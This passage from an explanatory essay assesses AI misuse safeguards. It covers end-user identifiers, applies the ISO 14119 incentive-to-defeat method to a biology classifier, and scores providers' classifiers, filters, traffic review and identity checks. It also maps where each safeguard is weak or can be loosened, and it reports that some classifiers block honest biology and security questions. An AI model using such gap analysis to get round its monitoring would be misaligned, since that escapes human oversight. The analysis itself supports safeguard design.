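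OpenAI's identifiers for end users let it block one person instead of a whole organisation. Each identifier is a code that stands for one end user and needn't reveal a name. When the customer sends real identifiers, much of the penalty for misuse falls on the person responsible. Suppose a writing app has 10,000 subscribers who pay $10 a month, and one of them repeatedly asks for help with a biological weapon. If the app sends real identifiers, it might lose only that subscriber and $10 a month. Otherwise, it could lose access to the model and up to $100,000 a month until it found a replacement.

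A customer can also fill in the field without identifying anybody. If it sends the same code for every user, OpenAI can't single out the offender, and blocking the code would block all of the customer's users. The customer gains nothing from this, so carelessness is the most likely cause. A code that changes with every visit is worse for the public, because a blocked person can return under a new code and no code builds up a history.

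OpenAI could look for both patterns without learning who anyone is. An app with 10,000 regular users should send roughly 10,000 codes, and most of them should reappear. OpenAI can still cut off the whole organisation if dangerous requests continue, and a customer that sends meaningless identifiers gives up the chance to reduce that risk with real ones.

### Complying is cheap

People have little reason to bypass a safeguard that doesn't get in their way. German safety engineers turned this observation into a formal test for machine guards, which became part of the standard ISO 14119, according to DGUV's *MaSeM*. The current European edition is CEN's *Safety of machinery* (2025). DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011), whose title refers to the incentive to defeat machine safeguards, explains the method:

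1. List every task that people do at the machine, including setting it up and clearing faults.
2. For each task, ask whether the machine's operating mode permits it, and whether anyone can do it without defeating the guard. If either answer is no, the incentive is high and the machine needs improvement.
3. Otherwise, ask someone who knows the machine what they would gain if the guard weren't there, such as speed or a better view. Rate each benefit 0 for none, + for slight or ++ for clear.
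4. If every rating is 0, the incentive is low. A single + or ++ means that an incentive exists.
5. Give the guard the rating of its worst task.

The method does not allow averaging, because a worker who defeats a guard for one rare task may never restore it. The survey suggests that unusual tasks are the problem. When asked which tasks most often lead workers to defeat safeguards, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults, and 52.1% named setup and adjustment.

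The same questions apply to an AI safeguard. Suppose the hospital software company had built its assistant on Fable 5 before August 2026, when the biology classifier was at its broadest. The ratings below are illustrative.

| Task | Possible with the safeguard? | Gain without the safeguard | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a staff meeting | Yes | None (0) | Low |
| Check whether two drugs interact | Usually, but a weaker model sometimes answers | Better answers (+) | Exists |
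| Explain how a toxin damages the liver | Often not | The task becomes possible | High |

The whole classifier gets a "high" rating, even if pharmacists rarely ask about toxins. An average over all sessions, like the one Anthropic published at launch, would hide this.

In the flow chart on Pilz's *Stop manipulation* (2020), a safety company's poster based on the standard, the manufacturer first tries to reduce the incentive to defeat a guard by changing the design or adding another operating mode. For example, a setup mode might run the machine slowly with its door open. If an incentive remains, the manufacturer then makes the guard harder to defeat, for example with a hidden switch. The standard doesn't tell manufacturers to remove a guard because it gets in the way. Verified access for security teams resembles a setup mode, since it permits dangerous work under tighter conditions. Anthropic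 changed the design when it retrained the biology classifier.

A safeguard can also place little burden on customers because it does very little. An alert system is almost no burden if nobody has to answer the alerts, but it may then protect nobody. Reducing the burden also can't deter someone who wants to do harm. DGUV points out that the method can be used to identify incentives but not to predict what people will do, which also depends on what their company tolerates.

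### How the main AI safeguards score

A safeguard scores 2 if it has the property, 1 if it partly has it, and 0 if it lacks it. The scores are judgements based on published rules and reports as of early December 2026. Adding up a safeguard's scores would be misleading, because customers can weaken it through a single gap even if its other scores are high.

Fable's real-time classifiers have the fewest gaps because they need almost nothing from the customer. EFS is easier for customers to accept than outside review of stored traffic, but it gives up some control. No safeguard scores 2 for making the party that caused a lapse bear the consequences, because strangers suffer much of the harm and penalties depend on somebody noticing the lapse.

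| Safeguard | Provider runs it on all traffic | Fail-closed | Follows the model | Measured continuously | Checks results | Lapse costs its cause | Cheap to comply with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained-in refusals | 2: part of the model | 1: no off switch, but a retrained model still answers | 2: in every copy, though retraining can erode them | 1: developers test mainly before release | 2: tests examine real answers | 1: bad publicity for the developer | 1: no work, but some honest requests fail |
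| Fable's real-time classifiers | 2: every request | 1: blocks hold, but there seems to be no public account of breakdowns | 2: every platform, though updates may arrive late | 2: each request as it happens | 2: they read requests and answers | 1: Anthropic risks its reputation, strangers bear the harm | 1: no work, but they block some honest biology and security questions |
| Microsoft's filters for harmful content | 1: approved customers can turn them off | 0: the model still answers without them | 0: only on Microsoft's cloud | 2: each request while they are on | 1: they screen content, but the minimum applies only to the setting | 0: loosening them carries no penalty in itself | 2: on by default and adjustable |
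| Anthropic's 30-day storage with outside review | 1: exempt customers' traffic is missing | 2: no storage, no access | 2: same rule on every platform | 2: automated systems analyse stored traffic | 2: reviewers can read flagged requests | 1: Anthropic can suspend a customer if it finds misuse | 0: customers must inform clients and change contracts |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | 1: the monitor is automatic, but the customer handles alerts | 0: no published rule stops the service if alerts go unread | 1: customers on Microsoft Foundry were still waiting in late November | 2: the monitor scans a rolling window | 1: it examines traffic, but there is no published test of responses | 1: a bank suffers from a stolen key, strangers from other misuse | 1: no fee, but storage and staff cost money |
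| Anthropic's identity checks for security work | 0: they check applicants, not traffic | 2: no approval, no extra access | 1: open to only some Bedrock customers | 0: mainly at application | 0: they examine documents, not later use | 1: a member who breaks the rules can lose access, if caught | 1: two days for basic access, weeks for more |
| Terms of use | 0: a contract checks no traffic | 0: the service runs until somebody notices a breach | 2: Anthropic's policy applies on every platform | 0: providers act when they learn of a breach | 2: they cover what a product does, whatever its settings | 1: suspension, if the provider finds out | 2: accepting them costs little |
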